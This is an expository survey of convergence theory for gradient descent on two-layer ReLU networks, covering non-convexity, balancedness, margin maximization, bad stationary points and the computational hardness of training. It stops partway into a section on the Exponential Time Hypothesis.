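# Convergence guarantees for gradient descent on two-layer neural networks: why they need assumptions about the training data, and which ones are used

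## Two-layer networks, gradient descent and a loss that is not convex

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training means choosing the weights so that the function's outputs match a set of examples. This is usually done with some form of gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them in small steps that reduce the error. A convergence guarantee is a theorem that this procedure ends in a good fit. Such theorems have long existed for linear models, where they cover any data. They are much harder to prove for neural networks, even for two-layer networks, which are about the simplest kind, and many of the existing theorems hold only for training data with a special structure.

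### The network and its losses

A two-layer network takes an input x, a vector of d numbers, and returns

f(x) = a_1 φ(w_1·x) + a_2 φ(w_2·x) + … + a_m φ(w_m·x).

Each term is one neuron. Neuron j takes the dot product of x with its input weights w_j (a vector, also called the hidden weights), applies a fixed function φ, called the activation, and multiplies the result by its output weight a_j (a number). The number m of neurons is the width, and θ stands for all the weights. The activation must be nonlinear, because if φ were linear, the whole sum would be one linear function of x, however many neurons it had.

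The standard choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), φ(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU neuron outputs zero for every input on one side of the plane w_j·x = 0 and grows linearly on the other side. The leaky ReLU, φ(z) = max(z, αz) with α between 0 and 1, has slope α where the ReLU is flat. Practical networks usually add a constant, the bias, inside each neuron. Theorists tend to leave it out because appending a 1 to every input has the same effect, as *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) points out.

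The training set consists of n pairs (x_i, y_i). In regression the target y_i can be any real number. In classification it is a label, +1 or −1, and the sign of f(x) is the network's prediction. A loss function measures the error on one pair, and the training loss L(θ) is its average over all n pairs. Regression usually uses the square loss, ½(f(x) − y)². Classification often uses the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y f(x))), which gets smaller the further f(x) lies on the correct side of zero but is always positive. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), is zero when y f(x) is at least 1.

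### Gradient descent and gradient flow

The gradient ∇L(θ) is the vector of partial derivatives of the training loss, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent steps the other way:

θ_(k+1) = θ_k − η ∇L(θ_k),

where η is the step size. Most of the proofs concern an idealised version, gradient flow, in which the steps become infinitely small and the update turns into a differential equation, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). The chain rule then gives dL/dt = −‖∇L(θ)‖², so the loss can never rise, and it falls as long as the gradient is not zero. With finite steps there is always the risk of overshooting, and somebody has to rule it out.

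A ReLU has no derivative at its kink, so theorists replace the gradient there with the Clarke subdifferential. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) defines this as the set of all limits of the gradient as smooth points approach the kink, together with every weighted average of those limits. For a single ReLU at zero, the set is the interval of slopes from 0 to 1. Gradient flow may follow the negative of any member of the set.

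### What convexity would give

A function L is convex if the straight line between two points of its graph never dips below the graph. In symbols, for any θ and θ′ and any λ between 0 and 1,

L(λθ + (1 − λ)θ′) ≤ λL(θ) + (1 − λ)L(θ′).

A differentiable convex function also lies above all of its tangent planes: L(θ′) ≥ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·(θ′ − θ). If ∇L(θ) = 0, this becomes L(θ′) ≥ L(θ) for every θ′, so θ is a global minimum. Gradient descent therefore cannot get stuck at a point that is not a global minimum.

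Suppose L is convex, has a minimiser θ*, and has a gradient that changes at a rate of at most β. For step sizes η up to 1/β, Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, proves that after k steps the excess loss L(θ_k) − L(θ*) is at most ‖θ_0 − θ*‖² / (2ηk). This bound holds for any starting point θ_0 and, for a linear model f(x) = w·x with the square loss, for any training data.

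If the loss is not convex but its gradient still has a bounded rate of change, the guarantee is much weaker. As long as the loss is bounded below, the smallest squared gradient norm over the first K steps still shrinks like 1/K, so gradient descent finds points where the loss is nearly flat. But the bound doesn't show whether the loss at such a point is at its minimum or far above it.

### Why a two-layer network is not convex

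All three losses are convex as functions of the prediction f(x). If the input weights were fixed and only the output weights were trained, f would be linear in the trained weights, so L would be convex. Training the input weights makes L non-convex because f is not linear in them, and two data points are enough to show this.

The loss L is not convex for a network of two ReLU neurons with output weights 1 and training inputs x = 1 and x = −1, both with target 1. With hidden weights (1, −1), the network computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x|, which fits both points perfectly, so the loss is 0. The swapped hidden weights (−1, 1) give the same function and the same loss. At the midpoint (0, 0), the network outputs 0 for every input, and its square loss is ½. A convex function that is 0 at both ends of a line segment cannot be positive in the middle.

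The trick works far beyond this case because reordering the neurons in a layer leaves the network's function unchanged, which is the starting point of *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019). *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) counts the resulting copies of a solution. If r is the smallest number of neurons that can fit the data perfectly, and that fit is unique up to reordering, then a network of width r has r! separate perfect solutions, or 120 for five neurons. Recent proofs still have to account for these copies. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026), where two neurons learn to imitate two fixed ones, the set of goals contains both the target pair and the swapped pair.

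For networks with more weights than data points, the loss is generally not convex even close to a solution, so the classical theory for convex losses does not take over once training gets near one. The minimisers of a convex function form a convex set, as Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) recall in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, whereas the perfect fits of such a network typically form a curved surface. For example, a single neuron with one data point, x = 1 and target 1, fits whenever a·w = 1 with w positive, which is one branch of a hyperbola. The weights (a, w) = (2, ½) and (½, 2) both fit, but their midpoint (1.25, 1.25) outputs about 1.56. If the two points move along the hyperbola towards (1, 1), their midpoint still outputs more than 1, however close they come.

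Gradient descent can fail on the same two data points, although non-convexity alone does not imply this. If both output weights again start at 1 but the hidden weights start at (0.1, 0.2), both neurons are active on x = 1 and output zero on x = −1. The ReLU is flat at x = −1, so the second data point contributes nothing to the gradient. Gradient flow raises f(1) from 0.3 to 1, f(−1) stays at 0, and training halts with a loss of ¼. This is a spurious stationary point, because the gradient is zero even though a network of the same width can reach zero loss. Training could fit both points if the network had a third neuron that started with a negative hidden weight and a positive output weight.

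### Two facts that hold for any data

Convexity is gone, but the formula for f has some structure of its own, and nearly every proof in this area uses it.

The ReLU and the leaky ReLU both satisfy φ(cz) = cφ(z) for positive c. Multiplying every weight in the network by c therefore multiplies the output by c², with one factor of c from each neuron's input weights and another from its output weight. This makes the output a 2-homogeneous function of the weights. In classification, only the direction of the weight vector θ affects the predicted labels, because rescaling θ by a positive factor never changes the sign of f(x). If a network classifies every training point correctly, scaling up its weights brings the logistic loss arbitrarily close to zero without ever reaching a minimum.

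Homogeneity also means that small weights produce a much smaller output. Dividing all the weights by 100 divides the output by 10,000. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, use this to show that the slope of the loss at each data point differs from its value at output zero only by an amount of order ‖θ‖² while the weights are small. The neurons interact only through those slopes, so when training starts from small weights, each neuron initially moves almost independently of the others.

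A second way to rescale is to multiply a neuron's input weights by c and divide its output weight by c, which leaves the function unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't prevent one layer from becoming huge while the other becomes tiny. In *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, Du, Hu and Lee (2018) explain that this seriously complicates the analysis, because the weights have no obvious bound and a tiny change in the small layer can change the gradient drastically. They then prove that gradient flow prevents such an imbalance from developing, because the difference a_j² − ‖w_j‖² keeps its starting value throughout training for every neuron, a property called balancedness.

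The proof takes a few lines. *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (2022) gives the equations of motion neuron by neuron:

dw_j/dt = a_j g_j and da_j/dt = w_j·g_j.

Here g_j is a weighted sum of the training inputs, where the weight on x_i depends on the current error at x_i and on whether neuron j is active there. The same g_j appears in both equations because φ(z) = φ′(z)z for these activations. Both a_j² and ‖w_j‖² have derivative 2a_j(w_j·g_j), so their difference is constant.

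The most useful consequence is that a_j never changes sign if |a_j| is at least ‖w_j‖ at the start. If |a_j| is strictly larger, a_j² can never fall below the positive constant a_j² − ‖w_j‖², so a_j cannot pass through zero. If the two are equal, they stay equal, and a_j can shrink at most exponentially fast, so it cannot reach zero in finite time. A ReLU neuron that starts out adding to the output therefore never switches to subtracting from it, and a proof only has to track the input weights.

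The condition on the initialization is restrictive. Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025) assume it for every neuron in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*. They remark that the default settings of the widely used software library PyTorch are very unlikely to satisfy it, and they construct an example in which training without it fails to fit the data.

Balancedness is also exact only for gradient flow. A finite step of size η changes a_j² − ‖w_j‖² by η²[(w_j·g_j)² − a_j²‖g_j‖²], which is small for small steps but can add up. In practice the drift seems mild. Du and colleagues ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent on a three-layer ReLU network with 1,000 data points, starting from small and balanced weights. The squared norms of the layers ended near 43, and those of neighbouring layers never differed by more than 0.14. But formal proofs typically cover only gradient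 flow, as *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) notes.

### From the network to the data

Each such conserved quantity limits where training can go, whatever the dataset, so having more of them would be useful. According to *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023), two-layer ReLU networks without bias have no others. Tsoy and Konstantinov see this shortage of universal invariants as the main obstacle to describing what a network learns throughout training, and they observe that most authors compensate by assuming some structure in the data.

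The most common such assumption is linear separability, which means that some vector w satisfies y_i w·x_i > 0 for every training point. The two-point example above is not separable in this sense, because no number w makes both w and −w positive. Another much-studied case is the XOR pattern, in which two opposite clusters carry one label and two clusters at right angles to them carry the other, so no line separates the labels. Other papers restrict how the inputs are drawn. In *When Both Layers Learn* (2026), gradient descent trains both layers of a two-neuron ReLU network to a global optimum from finitely many samples, but the inputs are Gaussian and the target is a linear function.

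Dana and colleagues still consider it an important open question in which regimes a network reaches a global minimum of its loss. In terms of the training set, the question is what conditions the data must meet to guarantee that gradient descent on a two-layer network reaches such a minimum.

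## What a convergence guarantee can promise

Papers on neural network training use the word "convergence" for several different claims. Six of them come up again and again, listed here roughly from the weakest to the strongest:

1. The gradient tends to zero.
2. The training loss tends to zero.
3. The training loss tends to zero at a stated rate.
4. The weights converge in direction, which means that θ/‖θ‖ has a limit.
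5. The limit is a KKT direction, which means that it meets the first-order conditions for the largest possible margin.
6. The limit has the largest margin of all directions.

The claims about direction matter mostly in classification, because the logistic loss has no minimum at which the weights themselves could settle.

### Small gradients on any data

Suppose the gradient changes at a rate of at most β, so that ‖∇L(θ′) − ∇L(θ)‖ ≤ β‖θ′ − θ‖. Integrating the gradient along the straight line from θ to θ′ gives

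L(θ′) ≤ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (β/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

A gradient step with η = 1/β moves the weights by −∇L(θ_k)/β. Substituting this yields the descent lemma, here in the form that Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, use:

L(θ_(k+1)) ≤ L(θ_k) − ‖∇L(θ_k)‖² / (2β).

The loss cannot fall below zero, so the decreases over K steps add up to at most L(θ_0). The smallest squared gradient norm among those steps is therefore at most 2βL(θ_0)/K, which is the 1/K bound mentioned earlier. The lemma does not determine how low the loss gets, because the decreases add up to a finite number whether training ends at a global minimum or on a plateau.

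Two-layer networks have a further problem, which is that no such β exists. For one neuron with the data point x = 1 and target 1, the loss is ½(aw − 1)² while the neuron is active. Its second derivative with respect to a is w², which can be as large as you like. Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, get around this by letting the step size depend on the weights. For two layers, their step η_k is a constant divided by

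(1 + √L(θ_k)) (1 + ‖θ_k‖ + ‖θ_k‖²).

With this choice, every step lowers the loss by at least η_k‖∇L(θ_k)‖²/4, so the sum of η_k‖∇L(θ_k)‖² stays below 4L(θ_0). The step sizes shrink as the weights grow, but the weights grow only through these steps, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that ‖θ_K‖² grows no faster than √K. The step sizes are therefore at least of order 1/√K, and the smallest squared gradient norm over K steps is at most of order 1/√K. For a network with D layers, the bound is of order 1/K^(1/D). If the weights stay bounded, it improves to 1/K.

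This theorem holds for any dataset, width and starting weights, but it requires an activation whose slope changes gradually, such as tanh or a smoothed ReLU, so it doesn't cover the ReLU itself.

Even so, a small gradient doesn't mean that the network fits its data. In the earlier two-point example where both neurons are active only on x = 1, training with the logistic loss instead makes f(1) grow without bound while f(−1) stays at 0. The gradient tends to zero, but the mean loss tends to ½ ln 2, about 0.35.

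Mu and Klabjan may have seen the same thing in practice. They trained networks with a smoothed ReLU on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, using layers that shared their weights. The loss of the two-layer network fell quickly, then levelled off at a higher value than the losses of the deeper networks. When they extended the run to 1,000 passes through the data, the weights kept growing even though the loss had stopped changing.

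*Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods* (Ibragimov and Jentzen, 2026) proves a related result about the weights themselves when the activation is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. For any dataset, if the weights stay bounded and the step sizes decrease suitably, gradient descent converges to a single point where the gradient is zero, and the paper gives a rate. The same holds for Adam, a popular variant that adapts the step size to each weight. But that point may be spurious, and the theorem doesn't apply when the logistic loss tends to zero, because the weights are then unbounded.

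### From a small gradient to a small loss

To get from small gradients to a small loss, a proof needs an inequality that connects the two. The best known is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality. It requires a constant μ > 0 such that, for every θ,

½‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μ(L(θ) − L*),

where L* is the lowest possible loss. If the gradient vanishes, the right-hand side must be zero, so every stationary point is a global minimum. Inserting the inequality into the descent lemma gives

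L(θ_(k+1)) − L* ≤ (1 − μ/β)(L(θ_k) − L*),

and the excess loss shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step. For gradient flow, dL/dt = −‖∇L‖² ≤ −2μ(L − L*), so the excess loss falls at least as fast as e^(−2μt). None of this requires convexity. Karimi and colleagues give the example x² + 3 sin²x, which is not convex but satisfies the inequality with μ = 1/32.

A two-layer network never satisfies it for all θ, except on trivial data. If all the weights are zero, the output is zero and so is the gradient, whatever the targets are. But training doesn't visit every θ, so it is enough to have an inequality along the path that it actually takes. Dana and colleagues define, up to a constant that rescales time,

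μ(t) = ‖∇L(θ(t))‖² / L(θ(t)).

Gradient flow then obeys dL/dt = −μ(t)L, and solving this equation gives

L(t) = L(0) exp(−∫μ(s)ds), with the integral running from 0 to t.

The formula is exact for any data, so it does not guarantee convergence by itself. In the example that ended on a plateau, μ(t) goes to zero so fast that the integral stays finite. A convergence proof has to rule this out, and Dana and colleagues do so using their assumption that the inputs are only weakly correlated.

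Suppose a single ReLU neuron is trained with the square loss on one data point, x = 1 with target 1, and both weights start at the same small positive number ε. Balancedness keeps a and w equal, so f(1) = a² and the formula gives μ(t) = 4a(t)², which rises from 4ε² to 4. The loss tends to zero for every positive ε, but f(1) takes about ln(1/ε) to reach ½, which is 4.6 for ε = 0.01 and 13.8 for ε = 0.000001. A theorem that covers every positive ε can therefore guarantee that the loss tends to zero, but it cannot give a single time bound that holds for all of them.

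### Margins and KKT directions

The margin of a network on a training point is y_i f(x_i), which is positive if the network classifies the point correctly. Since doubling all the weights quadruples every margin, theorists compare networks by the normalised margin, the smallest y_i f(x_i) divided by ‖θ‖². Making it as large as possible is equivalent to solving the following problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every i.

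A direction with normalised margin γ meets these constraints once ‖θ‖² reaches 1/γ, so the direction with the largest margin meets them with the smallest ‖θ‖.

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions extend the zero-gradient condition to constrained problems. They require numbers λ_i ≥ 0 such that θ is the sum of λ_i y_i ∇f(x_i), where the gradient is with respect to the weights and λ_i is zero unless point i has margin exactly 1. For the ReLU, members of the Clarke subdifferential replace the gradients. A weight vector points in a KKT direction if some positive multiple of it satisfies both the constraints and these conditions.

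Weights can converge without approaching a KKT direction. If the same single neuron starts at about (a, w) = (1.95, 0.25), gradient flow on the square loss keeps a² − w² at about 3.75 and converges to a point near (2, ½), where the loss is zero. The KKT conditions for this data point require a = w, so (2, ½) is not in a KKT direction. Its normalised margin is about 0.24, compared with 0.5 for (1, 1). Under the logistic loss, the same start does lead to the KKT direction, because both weights grow without bound while a² − w² stays constant, so their ratio tends to 1.

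### The theorem for the late phase

This happens far more generally. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) and *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) together prove the central theorem on the end of training, which covers bias-free ReLU and leaky ReLU networks of any width. If gradient flow ever brings the mean logistic loss below (ln 2)/n, the loss tends to zero, the norm of the weights tends to infinity, and their direction converges to a KKT direction.

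If the mean logistic loss is below (ln 2)/n, the sum is below ln 2, and so is each point's loss. Every point must then be classified correctly, since ln 2 is the loss at output zero. For n = 100 the threshold is about 0.0069, whereas a network that outputs zero everywhere has a loss of about 0.69. If all 100 margins were equal, each would have to be nearly 5 to reach the threshold.

The core of the proof is short for a two-layer network with the exponential loss, e^(−q_i), where q_i = y_i f(x_i). Let S be the sum of these losses over the training set, and let gradient flow minimise S. Because f is 2-homogeneous, θ·∇q_i = 2q_i, and therefore

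½ d‖θ‖²/dt = 2 Σ e^(−q_i) q_i ≥ 2S ln(1/S).

The inequality holds because no single term exceeds S, so every q_i is at least ln(1/S). If S is below 1, the right-hand side is positive and the weights grow. Meanwhile, S falls at the rate ‖dθ/dt‖², which is at least the square of the outward component of dθ/dt. Together, the two bounds show that ln(1/S) grows by at least the same factor as ‖θ‖², so the ratio ln(1/S)/‖θ‖² never decreases. Lyu and Li call this ratio the smoothed margin. It differs from the normalised margin by at most ln n/‖θ‖², and this difference vanishes as the weights grow. If S is 1 or more, ln(1/S) is not positive, so the inequality no longer guarantees that the weights grow and the argument fails.

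Lyu and Li also show that, for two layers, the loss falls as 1/(t ln t) and the norm of the weights grows as √(ln t), both up to constant factors.

But a rate for the loss does not guarantee that the direction θ/‖θ‖ converges. Lyu and Li construct a smooth homogeneous function, based on the "Mexican hat", on which the direction circles forever while the loss falls at the rate their theorem gives. Their own result therefore concerns only limit points, the directions to which the path keeps returning arbitrarily closely. Ji and Telgarsky proved that the path of θ/‖θ‖ has finite length, and therefore converges, for a class of functions that excludes endless oscillation and includes the usual ReLU networks.

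The theorem does not guarantee that training ever gets below the threshold. In the earlier example with the inputs 1 and −1, n is 2 and the threshold is ½ ln 2. The loss converges to exactly this value from above, so the theorem never applies. Ji and Telgarsky state that their analysis covers only the late phase and that a separate argument must show that the loss gets low enough first. Assumptions about the data are one way to supply that argument.

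Chatterji, Long and Bartlett (2021), in *When Does Gradient Descent with Logistic Loss Find Interpolating Two-layer Networks?*, prove a two-part guarantee for networks with a smoothed ReLU and fixed output weights. They first show that gradient descent with finite step sizes reduces the loss at a rate of 1/t, at any width, if the loss starts below 1/n^(1+C) for a certain constant C > 0. They then assume that the data form four tight clusters, two per label, and that the centres of oppositely labelled clusters have a small or negative dot product. Under these assumptions, if the network is wide enough, a single step from random weights very probably brings the loss below this threshold. Their theorem doesn't describe the direction of the weights.

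### A KKT direction need not have the largest margin

The constraints here are not convex, so the KKT conditions don't guarantee the best possible margin, as they would in a convex problem. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) proves that for some training data, a two-layer ReLU network has a positive probability of converging to a KKT direction that isn't even a local maximum of the margin.

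Gradient descent can drive the loss to zero without reaching the largest possible normalised margin. Consider two inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labelled +1. Suppose one neuron starts with a positive output weight and is active on both inputs, while a second is inactive on both. The second neuron receives no gradient, so it never moves. The first turns towards (0, 1) and grows, the loss tends to zero, and the normalised margin tends to 1/8. A network with one neuron pointing at each input would have a normalised margin of about 0.26.

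Vardi and colleagues show that a KKT direction is at least a local maximum if every training input has a nonzero dot product with every hidden neuron, which rules out idle neurons like the one above. For the squared ReLU, Ji and Telgarsky show that training comes close to the global maximum if the neurons' directions densely cover the whole sphere and end up near where they were. Lyu and colleagues point out that such a covering takes a number of neurons exponential in the input dimension. Suboptimal KKT directions exist even on symmetric data, so their proof that training reaches the globally largest margin on such data has to follow training from the start.

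### Conditions to check in a theorem

Lyu and colleagues' theorem for separable, symmetric data illustrates how much a guarantee depends on its conditions. It applies to gradient flow on a leaky ReLU network with m ≥ 2 neurons and holds with probability at least 1 − 2^(−(m−1)) over the random starting weights. It does not cover the case where early training sends all the neurons to the same side, which has probability ½ for two neurons but only about 0.002 for ten.

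The initialisation must also be "sufficiently small", meaning that for each random draw of the starting direction there is some positive scale below which the result holds. The theorem gives no formula for that scale, so nobody can use it to check whether a particular network started small enough. Dana and colleagues need no limit on the scale, but they require a width of at least 4 ln(n/ε) for n data points and a failure probability of ε. With 100 data points and ε = 0.01, that is 37 neurons.

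Moving from gradient flow to finite steps can change which networks a theorem covers. Lyu and Li prove a finite-step version of their result only for networks that are twice continuously differentiable away from zero weights, which excludes the ReLU. *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (2025) extends the analysis to non-smooth networks and constant step sizes, including when each step uses only a random part of the data, but it assumes that the normalised margin stays positive throughout the late phase.

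The order of limits also matters when a theorem involves both small initialisation and long training. For the single neuron that starts at a = w = ε, the loss approaches ½ if we fix the time and let ε go to zero, because the neuron does not have time to grow. If we instead fix ε and let time go to infinity, the loss goes to 0. Lyu and colleagues faced the same difficulty. In the limit of tiny initial weights, they could describe training at any fixed time after the neurons start to grow, but they wanted to know where training ends from one small, fixed initialisation. They therefore proved that once the weights are large enough and close enough to a direction that locally maximises the margin, gradient flow stays near that direction and ends with the same margin.

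## Why no guarantee covers every dataset

The case for restricting the data rests on three premises:

1. Gradient descent settles only at stationary points, whether they are good or bad.
2. The loss of a two-layer network has bad ones.
3. At small width, no efficient algorithm of any kind fits every dataset that the network could fit, unless P = NP.

If these are true, a theorem that guarantees a good fit has to restrict the data, the width, the starting weights or the guarantee itself. Mu and Klabjan's theorem covers any dataset but guarantees only a small gradient. Lyu and Li assume that the loss is already low. Most other authors restrict the data, usually together with the width or the starting weights.

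Zero loss is impossible on some datasets. If the same input appears twice with different targets, no function fits both. A bias-free ReLU network satisfies f(2x) = 2f(x), so it cannot output 1 at both x = 1 and x = 2, however wide it is. On such data, a theorem can at most guarantee convergence to the lowest loss the network can achieve, and a stationary point counts as bad only if its loss is higher than that.

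The first premise follows from the update rule, because the weights do not change where the gradient is zero. How much this harms the training of a two-layer network depends on what its bad stationary points are like and how easily training reaches them.

### Dead neurons

A ReLU neuron is dead on an input x if w_j·x is negative, where the ReLU is flat. If every neuron is dead on x_i, this data point contributes nothing to the gradient, as happened with x = −1 in the earlier two-point example.

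This may not last, because the other data points still move the neurons, and a neuron may turn far enough to become active on x_i. But a neuron that is inactive on every training point never moves again, as Boursier and Flammarion note.

In one common setting, gradient descent can get stuck only because of dead neurons. *Learning ReLU Networks on Linearly Separable Data* (Wang, Giannakis and Chen, 2019) considers the hinge loss, fixed output weights a_j and linearly separable data. At any stationary point of this loss, every neuron outputs zero on every data point whose loss is still positive. This is because a data point (x_i, y_i) with positive loss pushes each neuron j that is active on it in the direction a_j y_i x_i. Separability provides a vector u with y_i u·x_i > 0 for all i, so the component of each push along u has the same sign as a_j. The pushes on a neuron therefore cannot cancel,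 and the gradient can vanish only if there are none.

Suppose the starting weights of the m neurons are drawn independently from a distribution that is symmetric about zero, such as a Gaussian. For any nonzero input x, w_j and −w_j are equally likely, and exactly one of them is active on x (ignoring the case w_j·x = 0, which has probability zero). Each neuron is therefore dead on x with probability ½, and all m are dead on x with probability 2^(−m). The probability that all m neurons start out dead on at least one of n data points is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, n·2^(−m).

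With n = 1000 and m = 10, this bound is 1000/1024, or about 0.98, which is nearly useless. With m = 20, it is 1000/1,048,576, just under 0.001. A width of log₂(n/ε) neurons is enough to reduce the bound to ε, so the necessary width grows very slowly with the amount of data. The bound is exact for two opposite inputs, x and −x. The neurons cannot all be dead on both inputs at once, so the probability that they are all dead on one of them is 2·2^(−m), which is ½ for two neurons.

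An active neuron is of little use if its output weight has the wrong sign. Suppose the signs are also random and, as under the balancedness condition, training cannot change them. To fit a positive target, the network needs a neuron that is active on that input and has a positive output weight. Each neuron qualifies with probability ¼, so the bound becomes n·(¾)^m. For n = 1000, the bound is about 3.2 with 20 neurons, which is no longer informative because it exceeds 1, and about 0.0006 with 50. Reducing the bound to ε takes about 3.5 ln(n/ε) neurons, close to the 4 ln(n/ε) that Dana and colleagues require.

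These numbers apply only at the start of training. A neuron that is initially active on a data point can later become inactive on it, and then the initial count no longer helps.

### A local minimum at the best linear fit

Training can also get stuck when every neuron is active on every data point. Each ReLU is then on its linear side, so on the training set the whole network is a linear function, and it stays one under any small change of the weights. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, use this to construct a bad local minimum (a point that no nearby point improves on) for almost any dataset. Their network has a bias in each hidden neuron and another one added to the output. The theorem requires that:

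- the loss is the square loss and the network has a single output;
- no linear function plus a constant fits all the targets exactly;
- the inputs are all distinct;
- the activation has a positive slope for positive arguments and a different, non-negative slope for negative ones, as the ReLU and the leaky ReLU do;
- the width is at least 2.

Under these conditions, infinitely many local minima have the same loss as the best linear fit, and a network of the same width with other weights achieves a strictly lower loss.

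The construction uses the least-squares predictions ȳ_i of a linear function plus a constant, and a number C large enough to make every ȳ_i + C positive. One neuron computes ȳ_i + C, and the output bias subtracts C. The remaining neurons have a positive bias and an output weight of zero, so they are active but contribute nothing. Small changes to the weights leave every neuron active, so the network still computes a linear function plus a constant on the data, which cannot have a lower square loss than the least-squares fit. Multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number doesn't change the network's output, so there are infinitely many such solutions.

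Showing that a better fit exists takes more work. Yun and colleagues sort the data points by their linear predictions and let the neurons switch on or off between one group of points and the next. The network's function then bends, so it can correct errors that a straight line cannot.

A two-layer ReLU network can get stuck at a nonzero loss on just three data points, even when other weights fit them perfectly. Suppose the inputs are −1, 0 and 1, the targets are 1, 0 and 1, and each input has a 1 appended in place of a bias. The best linear fit is the constant ⅔, with a loss of 1/9. Two neurons with input weights (0, 1) and output weights ⅔ and 0 produce this fit. Both neurons are active on all three points and stay active after any small change of the weights, so the network remains linear on the data and its loss can't fall below 1/9. But input weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with output weights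 1 and 1 give |x|, which fits the data perfectly.

Adding neurons does not remove these minima, because the extra neurons can also be active on all the data. Restricting the data can remove the minima. If the inputs are linearly independent, as orthogonal inputs are, a linear function can fit any targets, so the second condition of the theorem fails.

### The computational hardness of training

A cleverer algorithm might avoid both traps, but complexity theory limits what it could achieve. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed proof of a "yes" in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also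 in NP. Most theorists believe P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

Linear programming can decide in polynomial time whether a single ReLU with output weight 1 can reach zero loss on a given dataset. It checks whether some w satisfies w·x_i = y_i wherever the target is positive and w·x_i ≤ 0 wherever it is zero. With two ReLUs, an algorithm also has to work out which neuron should be active on which points. *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier, 2021) cites a proof by Goel and colleagues that this makes the zero-loss problem NP-hard.

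An older, classic result concerns threshold neurons, which have only two possible outputs, depending on which side of a threshold their input falls. Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of three such neurons, with two hidden neurons feeding one output neuron, can classify every training point correctly. The ReLU result matters more here because gradient descent cannot train threshold neurons, whose slope is zero almost everywhere.

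Both proofs need the input dimension d to grow. If d and the width m are both fixed, an algorithm by Arora and colleagues trains the network in polynomial time for any convex loss. It uses the fact that n points allow only about n^d activation patterns per neuron, where a pattern records the points on which the neuron is active. Once the algorithm has fixed a pattern and an output sign for every neuron, f(x_i) is linear in the products a_j w_j, and finding the best weights is a convex problem. The algorithm solves one such problem for each combination, which makes about n^(dm) problems in total, or about 10^300 for 1,000 points in 10 dimensions and 10 neurons.

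Training can be hard even when the inputs have low dimension. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, proved that the zero-loss problem is NP-hard even for two-dimensional inputs, if the width can grow with the dataset. They also proved that for four ReLUs the problem is W[1]-hard with respect to the dimension d. Unless the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are equal, no algorithm can solve it in time F(d)·n^c with the same exponent c for every dimension, so the exponent of n must depend on d, as it does in the algorithm by Arora and colleagues.

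Training a network with several outputs is probably harder than any problem in NP. The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The problems that reduce to it form the class ∃ℝ, which contains NP and which most theorists expect to be larger. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow proved in 2021 that deciding whether a network can keep its total error below a given threshold is ∃ℝ-complete. Their proof relies on choosing which neurons to connect. Bertschinger and colleagues proved the same for fully connected two-layer ReLU networks with two inputs, two outputs and a width that grows with the data, where the target is zero error. Their result does not cover networks with one output.

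One step of gradient descent on a two-layer network takes roughly n·m·d operations. Suppose a theorem guaranteed that, on every dataset with a perfect fit, polynomially many steps bring the loss close enough to zero to distinguish it from the smallest positive minimum. Running gradient descent would then solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. (With random starting weights, randomised algorithms could solve all of NP efficiently, which theorists consider just as unlikely.) Any theorem with a polynomial time bound must therefore exclude some datasets at width two. Hardness does not rule out a theorem that guarantees convergence after an astronomically long time, but the bad stationary points are an obstacle to one.

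### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness leaves open how slow the best algorithm has to be. To get specific running times, theorists used to assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. According to the hypothesis, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

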